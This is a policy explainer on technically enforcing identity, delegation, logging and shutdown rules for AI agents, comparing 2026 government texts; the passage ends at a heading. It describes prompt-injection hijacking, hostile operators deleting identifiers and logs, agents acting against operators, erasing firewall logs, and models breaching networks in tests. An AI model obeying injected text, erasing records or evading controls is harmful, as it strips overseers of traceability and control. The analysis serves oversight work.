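# Which accountability and identification rules for AI agents can be technically enforced

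## What an AI agent is made of, and what it means to enforce a rule on it

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions through tools, accounts or other programs. While a chatbot answers its user, an agent can buy something, send a message, change a file or start another program, and it can take many such steps before a person reviews them. Companies offer agents as a service, and people with suitable computers can also build their own from downloadable parts.

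The *operator* is the person or organisation that runs an agent and controls the software around the model. The *principal* is the person or organisation the agent acts for, and a *counterparty* is any website, service, person or other agent it deals with. Governments have begun to ask that agents carry an identity, act under traceable authority, keep records and remain possible to stop. How well technology can enforce such rules depends largely on who controls each part of the agent and whether that party wants the rules to work.

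### One booking, part by part

Suppose a woman in Leeds asks a travel company's agent to book her a flight to Lisbon for under £200. Her request goes first to the ordinary program code around the model, called scaffolding, which holds the agent's instructions, its memory of earlier steps and a list of the tools it may use. The scaffolding combines these with her request into one text and sends it to the model, a very large file of numbers that a computer uses to turn input text into output text. The output might be a request to search for fares on 3 May. The model cannot run the search itself, so the scaffolding reads the request, queries the airline's website and adds the reply to the text it sends the model next.

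After perhaps twenty rounds, the output is an instruction to pay. The scaffolding then presents credentials, such as the woman's airline login and card details. It may also have started sub-agents, for instance one that only compares baggage fees. All of this code runs on a host computer, often one the operator rents from a cloud company.

| Part | Who controls it | Who can see it at work |
|---|---|---|
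| Model | The company that runs it, or the operator if it runs a downloaded copy | Whoever runs the model sees the text going in and out |
| Surrounding software | The operator | The operator |
| Host computer | The operator or a cloud company | A cloud company sees how much computing its customer uses, and usually much less of the purpose |
| Credentials | The airline or bank issues them; the operator's software holds them | The issuer sees each use |
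| Services called | The airline, the bank, the search site | Each service sees the requests that reach it |
| Sub-agents | Usually the operator | Often nobody outside |

The airline therefore sees a login, some searches and a payment, but not what the woman asked for. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction between a tool provider, who knows only the traffic that concerns its own service, and what it calls a "deployer", a company that runs an agent or its model for users and can in principle see everything. Sub-agents were already hard to detect in 2024. The paper noted that nobody had a method for determining when an agent had created one, even though stopping the parent may leave its sub-agents running.

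### Hashes, signatures, certificates and tokens

Most proposals for identifying agents use four tools that are much older than the agents. A *hash function* turns a message or file of any size into a short value, its hash. The same input always gives the same hash, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. A *digital signature* is a value that someone computes from the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the message and whether it has changed since.

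In a toy version, the message is the fare, 180, and the hash is the remainder after dividing by 11, which is 4. The signer's secret key is 7, and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. To sign, the signer raises 4 to the seventh power, giving 16,384, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 16. The airline receives "180, signature 16". It cubes 16, giving 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash it computes from 180. If somebody had changed the fare to 780 in transit, the hash would be 10, which would not match the 4 from the signature.

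A fare of 191 would also pass the check, because it too leaves a remainder of 4. Real hash functions avoid this by producing much longer values, commonly 256 bits. Anyone can also recover the secret 7 by noticing that 33 is 3 times 11, so real keys of this kind use numbers of more than 600 digits. Even then, a valid signature proves only that something with access to the secret key signed this exact message, not that the woman wanted the flight.

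A public key is a number that doesn't, on its own, show whose it is. A *certificate* is a signed statement, from a party that others trust, that a given key belongs to a given person, company or website. The certificates used by secure websites show who controls a web address, but don't show whether the shop at that address is honest.

An *access token* is a digital pass that lets its holder use a service within stated limits and for a stated time. The airline might issue one that allows bookings on the woman's account until midnight, and it can withdraw the token earlier, which is called revocation. Many tokens work for whoever holds them, but only with the service that issued them. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that tokens under OAuth, a common standard for giving a program access to an account, cannot link one agent's activity across different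 counterparties, or link a sub-agent to the agent that created it.

### Why ordinary identity fits badly

A passport ties a name to one body, which is in one place at a time and changes slowly. AI agents have no equivalent of that body, and one model can serve thousands of users at once. Chan and colleagues therefore proposed in 2025 to count *instances*. An instance is the model and its basic software as they run for one user, with that user's history, tools and memory. They compared it to a running program, to which an operating system gives its own process number. Two instances of one model can behave quite differently, so a counterparty may have good reason to admit one and refuse the other. An instance need not correspond to a specific piece of hardware, because a computer can process requests from several instances in a single batch.

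Copying makes things worse because an instance's memory and history are data, and its secret key often is too. An operator who duplicates all three has two copies that produce valid signatures under one name. Conversely, a user can shut an agent down and start another with the same inputs and memory. Chan and colleagues observed in the 2024 paper that an investigator may then have to join the records of two agents that are in effect one.

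An operator can also replace the model, rewrite the instructions or add a tool that makes payments while the agent keeps its name, key and certificate. A test result from March may therefore describe little of what runs under that name in June. Network addresses don't reliably identify an agent either, since they change and several users can share one.

### What researchers proposed

*Visibility into AI Agents* is now mainly of historical interest, but much of the later debate follows its division into identifiers, monitoring and logs. An *agent identifier* is a code or credential that marks an agent, or a group of agents, and links it to information such as its operator. The designer must decide which outputs carry the identifier, who can read it, and whether it identifies a specific agent or only shows that an agent was involved. An "agent card" could hold further details, such as test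 results, permissions and the people responsible. If people reported a scam, a regulator could use the identifier to find the agent's card and ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down.

The same paper defines real-time monitoring as automated review of an agent's activity as it happens, with the power to block a step. It needs no stored records, which matters to business customers with confidential data, but it catches only what a program can recognise immediately, such as use of a forbidden tool, a leaked card number or spending above a cap. Activity logs are for reconstructing an incident afterwards, which takes longer. They put privacy at risk, because a full record of an agent that runs someone's errands is close to a full record of that person.

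Chan and colleagues built these measures around deployers, who already see the traffic, but acknowledged that a malicious actor could run a downloaded system precisely to avoid detection. As a fallback, they looked to cloud companies, which can notice very large deployments by the computing power they use. This would not detect a single agent running on a home computer.

The 2025 paper shifted attention from agents themselves to *agent infrastructure*, its term for shared systems outside agents that shape what agents can do. It compared these systems to road infrastructure such as traffic lights and speed cameras, which affect everyone who drives past, unlike driver training, which works on the individual driver. Part of the paper's catalogue concerns attribution. Identity binding confirms a legal identity and links it to an agent or its actions. The identity need not be public, since an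 intermediary could hold the name until a court or an injured party needs it. Certification covers claims about an agent, such as which tools it can reach, and an agent ID carries those claims.

Other measures act during a transaction. "Agent channels" would give agents a separate entrance to a service, which the service could close in an emergency while human customers kept using theirs. "Oversight layers" would flag a doubtful step and let a person or a trusted program reject it. The paper also proposes protocols for agents to communicate with each other and devices that hold them to agreements. For use after something has gone wrong, it adds incident reporting and ways to undo an agent's actions. These measures differ in how many people must take part. An agent ID is useless unless others recognise it, whereas a single company can install an oversight layer and benefit immediately.

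### When a rule is technically enforceable

A catalogue of measures does not settle whether a rule will hold. A rule on agents is technically enforceable to the extent that it passes three tests:

- Can an outsider check compliance without taking the operator's word?
- Does the check survive an opponent who wants to defeat it?
- Can someone refuse or stop the agent when it fails the check?

A rule might limit an agent to spending £200 of a customer's money a day. The travel company could write the limit into the agent's instructions and announce that it has done so. That is *self-attestation*, a statement an operator makes about its own agent that nobody else checks, so the rule fails the first test. The customer's bank could instead set the limit on her card. The bank sees every charge without asking the travel company, the agent has no ordinary way to change the bank's records, and the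 bank can decline any payment over the limit. The bank is then a *checkpoint*, a service that an agent must go through to act and that can refuse it. A *kill switch*, any outside means of stopping an agent or the model behind it, is another way to meet the last test.

If the bank capped each purchase but not the daily total, the agent could get around the limit by splitting a payment in two. Even with a daily cap, it could overspend by using a second card. The bank also cannot tell whether the woman wanted to go to Lisbon. It therefore enforces a narrower rule than "the agent shall spend only as its principal wishes", and enforceable versions of a rule will often be narrower than the rule a legislature intended.

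Handing the check to a third party helps only if that party carries it out. Chan and colleagues cited TRUSTe, later TrustArc, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without carrying out any checks. They also cited evidence that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it, apparently because the worse sites had more reason to seek the seal.

Enforcement can also happen before or after a violation. The bank's limit *prevents* the overspend. A monitoring program that raises an alarm after the payment *detects* it, which is more useful if the airline gives refunds. A signed log that leads investigators to the travel company *attributes* it, but by then the money may be gone. Attribution can still deter, but only a person or company that a court or business partner can reach, because an agent cannot pay a fine. A measure that serves one of these purposes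 may not serve the others, so a rule requiring agents to be traceable does not ensure that violations are prevented.

### Four cases

The same check can hold in one situation and fail in the next, depending on who is working against it.

A *cooperative agent* follows its instructions, and its operator follows the rules. If the Lisbon booking goes well, for example, the agent presents its identifier when the airline asks for one, and the travel company's statements about the agent are true. With cooperative agents, technical measures mainly prevent mix-ups and make honest claims easier to believe.

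A *hijacked agent* belongs to an honest operator, but an outsider has made it serve other purposes. The fare page might contain text, invisible to human readers, that directs any visiting agent to send money elsewhere. Chan and colleagues gave the example of an attacker using such a "prompt injection" to drain a user's bank account. The login is genuine and the signatures verify, but the operator still controls the surrounding software and will want to stop the agent as soon as it learns of the problem.

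A *disobedient agent* acts against the instructions of its own honest operator, with no outsider involved. The closest recent examples come from testing. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. These incidents count as disobedience only where the model had been instructed to stay inside the test, because a model told to attack in a test environment that someone forgot to seal off is following its instructions.

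A *hostile operator* controls the agent's software, and perhaps its hardware, and wants to escape the rules. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described such operators in November 2026, reporting that attackers were taking agent software meant for authorised security testing and running it on cheap open models or on access from illegal resellers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Such an operator can delete any identifier, log or spending limit in the agent's own software. The only remaining controls are those held by other parties, such as the bank, the airline, the cloud company and perhaps the chip maker.

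### How strong the opponent may be

The second test is whether a check survives an opponent, and it became much harder to pass during 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures how well models can attack simulated computer networks called "cyber ranges". In April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimated that the same attack would take people 20 hours.

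On 1 December AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the range as a fictional company's network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed its security design. The models had one goal, to gain administrative control of the company's research systems, and received no human help.

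Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $168 and lasted 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, against $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The institute said the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI gives that rating to models that can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

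Several conditions favoured the models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with them. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) adds that one standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons, the software patches dated from before September 2026, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on. However, AISI thought that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results.

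The testers told these models to attack, so the runs measure the ability to attack and not how often an agent would attack its own operator. That ability matters to any operator that keeps an agent's logs, signing keys and off switch on its office network, behind the general kind of defences that Zero Energy imitates. An alert security team might notice an intruder that needs most of a day to get through. The range had automated protection on its machines but no security team, so the results don't show how much difference one would make.

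## What governments have asked for

During 2026 several governments published rules or proposals for AI agents. Most are advice to the organisations that run agents, or proposals by members of the US Congress. The European Union's AI Act does bind companies, but the EU adopted it in 2024 and wrote it for AI systems in general. Under most of these texts, agents should be identifiable, their authority should be traceable, records should be kept, and it should be possible to stop them. The texts differ mainly on who does the checking and how far to rely on an operator's own word.

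### Who has to comply

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build the agents or buy them. IMDA launched it in January 2026 and updated it on 20 May, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). For the May version, IMDA drew on comments from more than 60 companies. The framework creates no legal duties, and IMDA words its recommendations as things an organisation "should consider".

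China's *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents* don't bind operators directly either, though they sound more official. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the state planning commission and the industry ministry issued them on 8 May. Xinhua, the state news agency, called them "guidelines" in *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). An English translation appears in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. Most of the Opinions' 38 numbered items direct officials and industry to "explore", "promote" or "develop" something, and the text contains no penalties and no effective date. The date 15 July 2026, which some accounts give as the day the Opinions became enforceable, appears in neither the text nor a CAC official's answers to the press. The official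 described the next steps as better supporting policies, coordination between ministries and monitoring.

The Opinions could still lead to binding rules. They support mandatory standards for healthcare, transport, media and public security. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where agents may operate and to impose filing requirements, testing and product recalls under existing law. For office work and entertainment, the Opinions call for lighter oversight through self-assessment, reporting and industry self-regulation.

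On 1 July China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, followed with security guidelines for organisations that deploy or use agents. Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* (2026) records a consultation of only two weeks, from 31 March to 15 April. USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* calls the document a "practice guideline", meant to support organisations and individuals from an agent's first assessment to its decommissioning. Its legal weight therefore comes from the cybersecurity, data and privacy laws that it helps them follow. Consultation on a further draft, about the security of agents' interactions, closed on 12 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Network Security Standard Practice Guide on AI Agent Interaction Security Requirements* (2026).

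Cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote joint guidance, which the Australian Signals Directorate published. Like Singapore's guidance, it is advice, but it is much more cautious. It tells government, industry and operators of critical infrastructure that the agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. IMDA, by contrast, presents as a case study an agent that calculates and pays salaries, which a company strictly following the joint guidance would not run.

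The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide or use AI systems, including agents. Its rules on logs and human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring or judging creditworthiness, but ordinarily not to an agent that books flights. Most of these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. The Act's disclosure duties, in Article 50, also cover many systems that are not high-risk, and took effect in August 2026. Nair (2026) reported in September that there had been no enforcement action over the behaviour of agents in the first five weeks.

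In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards that private companies are generally free to ignore. In February 2026, the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed that NIST's cybersecurity centre demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents. Much of the paper consists of questions, on which NIST took comments until 2 April. One of its authors was due to speak about the answers on 10 November. The talk's announcement, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), reported more than 600 formal responses and still described the project as "planned".

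The most detailed American proposal is a discussion draft from Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia. The Office of Sen. Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), whose stated purpose is to promote competition, would give people the right to have an agent act for them on any online platform with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. The platform would have to let the agent in. In return, the agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and accept a list of duties. A person who ran an agent at home for their own shopping would also count as a provider and have to register.

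The Stop Rogue AI Act is a security bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) first reported it on 3 September, as a response to incidents such as when OpenAI agents under test hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A press release, Office of Rep. Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), dates the introduction to 9 September. NIST would have a year from enactment to write standards for finding, verifying and controlling agents. Those standards would be guidance for most companies, but federal agencies and their contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. This could spread the safeguards more widely, because a supplier may prefer to sell one product to everyone.

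### Identity

IMDA recommends that each agent have its own identity, which it can prove cryptographically to its organisation, its user or another agent. The organisation should tie that identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. (The link to a supervising agent is useful only if the supervisor's identity leads to a person or a department.) The organisation should also record the capacity in which the agent acts, since the same agent may sometimes work independently and sometimes on behalf of a named employee. A central system should issue and track all the identities so that the organisation can find and remove agents that are no longer needed.

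With such a system, the travel company from the Lisbon example could tell which of its agents made a booking and for which customer. The airline would learn this only if the company chose to share it. IMDA's advice mostly concerns a register that an organisation keeps of its own agents, so it is useful for tracing mistakes but much less useful against an operator with something to hide.

The joint guidance similarly recommends that each agent carry a verified, cryptographically secured identity and use short-lived credentials, according to CyberScoop. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can steal keys that an organisation leaves unchanged, shares among several agents or protects badly, and can then act as the agent. Short-lived credentials limit how long an attacker can use a stolen key.

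Even a securely managed identity does little to protect against a hijacked agent, as a hypothetical example in the same guidance shows. An organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and, for convenience, gives it wide access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it makes the agent alter contracts and approve payments. Because the agent acts under its real identity, the logs look legitimate and the organisation notices late. The identity check correctly identified the agent, but narrower permissions would have limited the damage.

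China's Opinions come closest to a register that outsiders could consult. They describe platforms that would give agents a digital identity, let other parties search for them, and record their capabilities, developer, deployment method, protocols and compliance certificates. An airline could then look up an unknown agent instead of relying on its operator to identify it. But the Opinions, in Geopolitechs' translation, ask the authorities only to "explore" such platforms. They leave the main design choices open, including whether registration would be compulsory, who would verify the entries, and whether an identity would belong to a product or to each running instance. If it belonged to the product, thousands of users' agents could share one entry.

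Booth and colleagues raised several of the same design questions without answering them. They asked what information an agent's identity must include, whether the identity should last or exist only for one task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. On the last point, they also asked, "How would this be enforced?" They limited the project's first phase to agents inside an enterprise, where an organisation has more control over both the agents and the systems they use. That phase excludes external agents from untrusted sources, though later phases could cover public-facing agents.

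NIST's decision to start with agents used inside one company is sensible, because the same organisation issues the credentials, runs the agents and owns the databases, so established standards such as OAuth can cover much of what is needed. But this postpones the case in which identification matters most to a counterparty. An airline needs to know what to do when an unfamiliar agent presents a customer's password, whereas it rarely needs a federal standard to recognise its own agents.

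Warner's draft does deal with unfamiliar agents, but it lets the FTC accept self-attestation, in which a provider vouches for itself in its registration. The FTC or a certification body would then have up to 180 days to evaluate the registration. Office of Sen. Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, which explains the draft, presents registration as a safeguard against malicious apps that pose as helpful ones, such as "This Is Your Digital Life", the app associated with Cambridge Analytica. However, access under the draft depends on registration, not on a completed evaluation. If the FTC used the self-attestation option, a fraudster could register a new company, make false statements and operate for months before anyone checked its statements. The platform could shut out the agent if it noticed the fraud, but only after the registration had helped the agent gain access.

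One argument for self-attestation is that Warner wants small companies, and even individuals, to be able to offer alternatives to the platforms' own agents, and a six-month wait for approval would favour firms with the money to wait. The draft also permits the FTC to use self-attestation without requiring it. As a compromise, the FTC could admit new providers on their own word for low-stakes tasks and require an evaluation before their agents could access bank accounts. The draft allows for this because it would let the FTC set special terms for commercial settings that raise privacy, financial or safety concerns.

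The draft would require certification bodies to publish their standards and reassess providers periodically. A certificate would create a presumption that the provider complies, which others could rebut with evidence. No certifier could get most of its revenue from a single provider or platform, but it could still depend on the industry as a whole. A certifier with forty clients who all want easy approval would satisfy the revenue rule, and could hand out certificates as loosely as TRUSTe did its privacy seals.

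Gottheimer takes the opposite view of self-attestation. Under his bill, NIST's standards would help organisations verify who built and operates each agent through what his office calls "verifiable identity and provenance — not just a vendor's word". The office's release does not specify who would do the verifying or what evidence would count. The stricter standard is also easier to adopt in Gottheimer's setting, because a company can block an unverified agent that has no right to be on its network. Warner's draft would give agents such a right on large platforms, so a mistaken identification there would have worse consequences, yet its initial check is weaker.

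The companies that endorsed Gottheimer's bill include the domain-name seller GoDaddy and the network firm Infoblox, which praised it for promoting standards built on the internet's existing domain name system. Both may well be right that this would scale, but they would also probably gain business from it.

Two other rules concern disclosure. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A shop assistant who gets a call from an agent would learn that the caller is an AI, but not which agent it is or whom it is calling for. The article doesn't cover an agent that deals only with the shop's website. MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots* reported that Laurel Lee and Valerie Foushee introduced the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act in the US House, which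 would require AI-powered web crawlers to disclose their identity and purpose to the websites they visit. Operators who already hide their crawlers have little reason to comply unless websites can find out who runs them.

### Delegated authority

An identity shows which agent is acting, but a counterparty also needs to know whether anyone authorised the action. IMDA advises that an agent's permissions should cover only what the task needs, last for a limited time or session, and not be transferable by default. It also advises that people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have, so an employee who cannot open the salary database should not be able to send an agent to read it. The organisation should record each delegation clearly.

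IMDA acknowledges that current systems don't handle this well. Authorisation systems usually grant a fixed set of permissions in advance, but an agent may need different ones halfway through a task. Authentication systems are usually designed for one individual, but an agent may serve several people with different permissions, or start sub-agents that start their own.

In the payroll case study, Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, describes how a stricter arrangement could work. At the start of each monthly cycle, the human resources director issues a signed credential to the agent. The credential lists the employee records the agent may use, the rates for compulsory contributions, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total for the bank transfer. A protected area of the computer's hardware holds the personal data and checks each of the agent's actions against the credential.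 It blocks any action the credential does not allow and records the attempt.

This check enforces the advice to limit an agent's authority, so even a hijacked agent could not exceed the maximum. A false expense claim below the limit could still get through, because the credential covers only permitted amounts and categories and cannot be used to verify that an employee took the taxi. This account is Terminal 3's own description of its product.

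China's Opinions divide decisions into those only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make independently. Users are to keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous decisions and the final say over them. The Opinions do not specify which actions belong in each category. Geopolitechs lists some of the questions this leaves open, such as whether an agent may make a payment, delete a file or approve a loan without asking.

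Another IMDA case study suggests that such a division can work within one company. Dayos, which automates business software, sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent resolves about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30 per cent it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve, and it does not touch the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes. Dayos could write these classes because it knows its own systems. A national rule would have to fit payments, medical records and factory equipment, which may be why the Opinions leave the details for later.

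Warner's draft has the most specific rule on passing on authority. An agent could not hand a user's authority to another party without the user's "express, specific, and revocable authorization", and the recipient would owe the user the same duties. Before the travel agent could pass the hotel search to another company's agent, the woman in Leeds would have to agree to that specific handover. The wording refers to systems "operated by another entity", so it probably does not restrict the same provider's sub-agents. This keeps the rule practical, because a provider may start dozens of sub-agents for one errand. It also means that the user's record of consent could stop at the provider, even if its sub-agents carried out many more steps.

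To make delegation verifiable, the draft from the Office of Sen. Warner would give NIST 180 days to identify or write standards for credentials with a limited scope, checks on an agent's identity and registration, immediate revocation and auditable records. That deadline looks optimistic. In February Booth and colleagues were still asking how to handle an agent that acts on someone's behalf and how to bind its identity to a human's. Their demonstration project was still "planned" in the advance notice for Galluzzo's November talk, and its first phase would cover only agents inside an enterprise, which is the easier setting.

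### Records

The EU's AI Act has the firmest rule on records. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the organisation using the system to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A regulator can check whether the logs exist, but it is harder to check whether they are true, since they might incriminate the party that keeps them and Article 12 does not expressly require that later changes be detectable.

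IMDA recommends that nobody be able to delete the records of an agent's failures. It also advises organisations to decide first what the logs are for and to prioritise payments and database changes, because an agent works so fast that it can produce far more logs than people can read. Organisations can also log an agent's plan and stated reasoning, but IMDA cautions that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did.

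An example from the Australian Signals Directorate shows why an agent should not be able to erase records. An organisation gives an agent broad access so that it can install security updates. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the insider is not on the privileged IT team. Keeping the logs on a system the agent cannot write to would prevent the loss, no matter how the insider worded the request.

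Warner's draft treats records mainly as a protection for the user. An agent would have to keep real-time records of what it did for a user, show them to the user on request, and delete them if the user ordered it to. Deletion would protect the user's privacy, but someone who had used an agent to defraud sellers could also have its records deleted before the sellers complained. The platform's own logs would remain, but they wouldn't include the user's instructions to the agent.

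The Opinions call for exploring blockchain and similar technologies to make agents' behaviour verifiable and traceable in "key application scenarios". A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep, which makes it hard for any one of them to alter past entries alone, but it doesn't ensure that an entry was true when it was first recorded. Gottheimer's bill would have NIST cover tamper-proof logs as well, and Booth and colleagues asked how to ensure that agents keep such logs of both their actions and their intent. Intent is harder to log than actions, because a program can record that an agent sent £180 to an airline, while it can record the reason for the payment only as text that the model produced.

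### Stopping an agent

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that a person can interrupt them, through a "stop" button or a similar procedure, and bring them to a halt in a safe state. The safe state matters for agents because stopping one partway through a task can leave a problem for someone to fix, such as a customer who has been charged for a ticket but has no confirmed booking.

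IMDA recommends matching the intervention to the severity of the problem. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one might pause the agent until a person reviews it. For a catastrophic failure, IMDA suggests terminating the agent and having a fallback take over its work. It also recommends refusing actions by default when the approval system fails, for example because no supervisor is reachable. Without that default, an attacker could get a payment through by making the supervisor unavailable.

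Reviewers may also approve too much. IMDA therefore suggests measuring how often they reject or change an agent's proposals and how long they take to decide. A reviewer who accepts everything within two seconds may not be reading the proposals, but a low rejection rate could equally mean that the agent is good. The five countries' agencies also want human approval for high-impact actions, and CyberScoop notes that they leave it to the system's designers, not the agent, to decide which actions those are.

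All of this relies on an operator who wants the agent to stop. Warner's draft also gives others the power to stop it. A user could revoke the agent's authority, and the FTC would set up a way to notify the platform promptly. The FTC could remove a provider from the register. A platform could refuse an agent whose provider had not registered, whose user had withdrawn consent, or which had "repeatedly" helped with fraud or other malicious activity.

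The word "repeatedly" sets an awkward threshold for hijacked agents, because one can empty an account in a single attempt. The draft would also let the platform set security standards, file them with the FTC and deny access to an agent that failed to meet them. The platform would have to report each denial to the FTC, give the provider its reasons and allow 14 days to fix the fault, though it could keep the agent out in the meantime. The 14-day figure is in brackets in the draft, so Warner's office may still change it. Because platforms have a commercial motive to call a rival's agent unsafe, the provider could appeal, and the FTC could restore access if it found the denial arbitrary or unsupported.

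Gottheimer's bill would have NIST show organisations how to deny or revoke an agent's access and actions at any time. For that to work, the systems the agent uses must apply the change. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a fault in which a system checks an agent's permissions once, at start-up, and relies on the saved result from then on. The agent could then keep using a permission after the organisation had withdrawn it. Checking permissions at each step avoids this but is somewhat slower.

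The Opinions use product regulation, with recalls for agents in sensitive sectors and tools for blocking bad behaviour and recovering from it. They don't explain what a recall would mean for software that users have already copied. In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their models, according to the office of Representative Ted Lieu, who supports the bill.

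### The main texts compared

| Text | Who it addresses | Force and stage | Identity | Delegation | Records | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore framework (IMDA) | Organisations deploying agents | Advice; updated May 2026 | Unique, provable, tied to someone responsible | Limited, recorded, non-transferable by default | No deletion of failures | Pause or terminate; refuse by default |
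| China's Opinions (Geopolitechs) | Authorities and industry | Policy document; issued May 2026 | "Explore" registration platforms | Three classes of decision | "Explore" traceability in key uses | User has final say; recalls in sensitive sectors |
| Five-country guidance (Australian Signals Directorate) | Government, industry, critical infrastructure | Advice; published | Cryptographic, with short-lived credentials | Minimum necessary access | Continuous monitoring | Human approval for high-impact actions |
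| EU AI Act | Providers and users of AI systems | Binding; Article 50 in effect since August 2026, delay to high-risk duties proposed in 2025 | People must learn they are dealing with AI | No agent-specific rule | High-risk: automatic logs, kept six months | High-risk: a person can halt the system |
| NIST concept paper (Booth and colleagues) | Enterprises | Voluntary; project planned | Open questions; untrusted outside agents left for later | Link agents to users | Open question on tamper-proof logs | Revocation of keys |
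| AI AGENT Act (Office of Sen. Warner) | Agent providers and large platforms | Discussion draft; would bind | FTC registration, possibly by self-attestation | Specific consent to pass authority on | Real-time; user may delete | User, platform or FTC can end access |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (Office of Rep. Gottheimer) | NIST, federal agencies and contractors | Bill introduced September 2026 | More than a vendor's word | Approved limits on each agent | Agent inventory and tamper-proof logs | Revoke access at any time |

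## Agent identifiers and what a signature proves

Governments broadly agree that an agent should have an identity, but few of their texts specify what that identity should belong to. Suppose the woman in Leeds, with her flight booked, asks the travel company's agent to buy her a £60 cabin bag, and the agent orders 40. The shop sends them and she refuses to pay. An identifier on that order could name the operator, the product, the model version or the running instance that placed it, and each would help answer a different question.

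### Four things an identifier can name

The shop needs the operator's name to know whom to bill or sue. A court usually needs that name too, but the name doesn't explain what went wrong. A product name, such as release 5.2 of the travel assistant, shows which other customers' agents have the same instructions and tools, so the company can warn those customers or withdraw the release. The model version also matters to other companies, because if the model misreads quantities on order forms, their agents that use it may do the same. The travel company probably can't fix that.

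An instance identifier identifies the conversation that produced the order. With the records of that conversation, an investigator could check whether the woman typed 40 by mistake, whether hidden text on a web page changed the number, or whether the model made the mistake on its own. The company could also stop that one instance and leave its other customers' agents running. But the identifier is useless if the operator has kept no records under it.

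*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued for giving each instance of an AI system its own identifier. It compared these identifiers to aircraft tail numbers, which pick out one particular Boeing 747 and also lead to information about all 747s. Each ID would contain a unique string and attributes such as past incidents, test results, the agent's instructions, and any agents that it created or that created it. If, for example, a user told one agent to run an influence campaign and it started a separate agent for each person it targeted, an investigator who found one of those agents could trace it back to the original.

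For most of the paper, an instance is roughly one chat session, and regenerating a chatbot's answer creates a new instance. This definition suits the chatbots of 2024 better than an agent that keeps a memory for months. Chan and colleagues acknowledged that it ignores memory and put a more general definition in an appendix.

Many familiar identifiers are easy to copy. An agent can send its name with each request, but an impersonator can send the same name. An ID is trustworthy only if nobody altered it on the way, its claimed author wrote it, it belongs to the instance that presents it, and the recipient trusts the author. Digital signatures can meet some of these conditions.

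### One signed order, step by step

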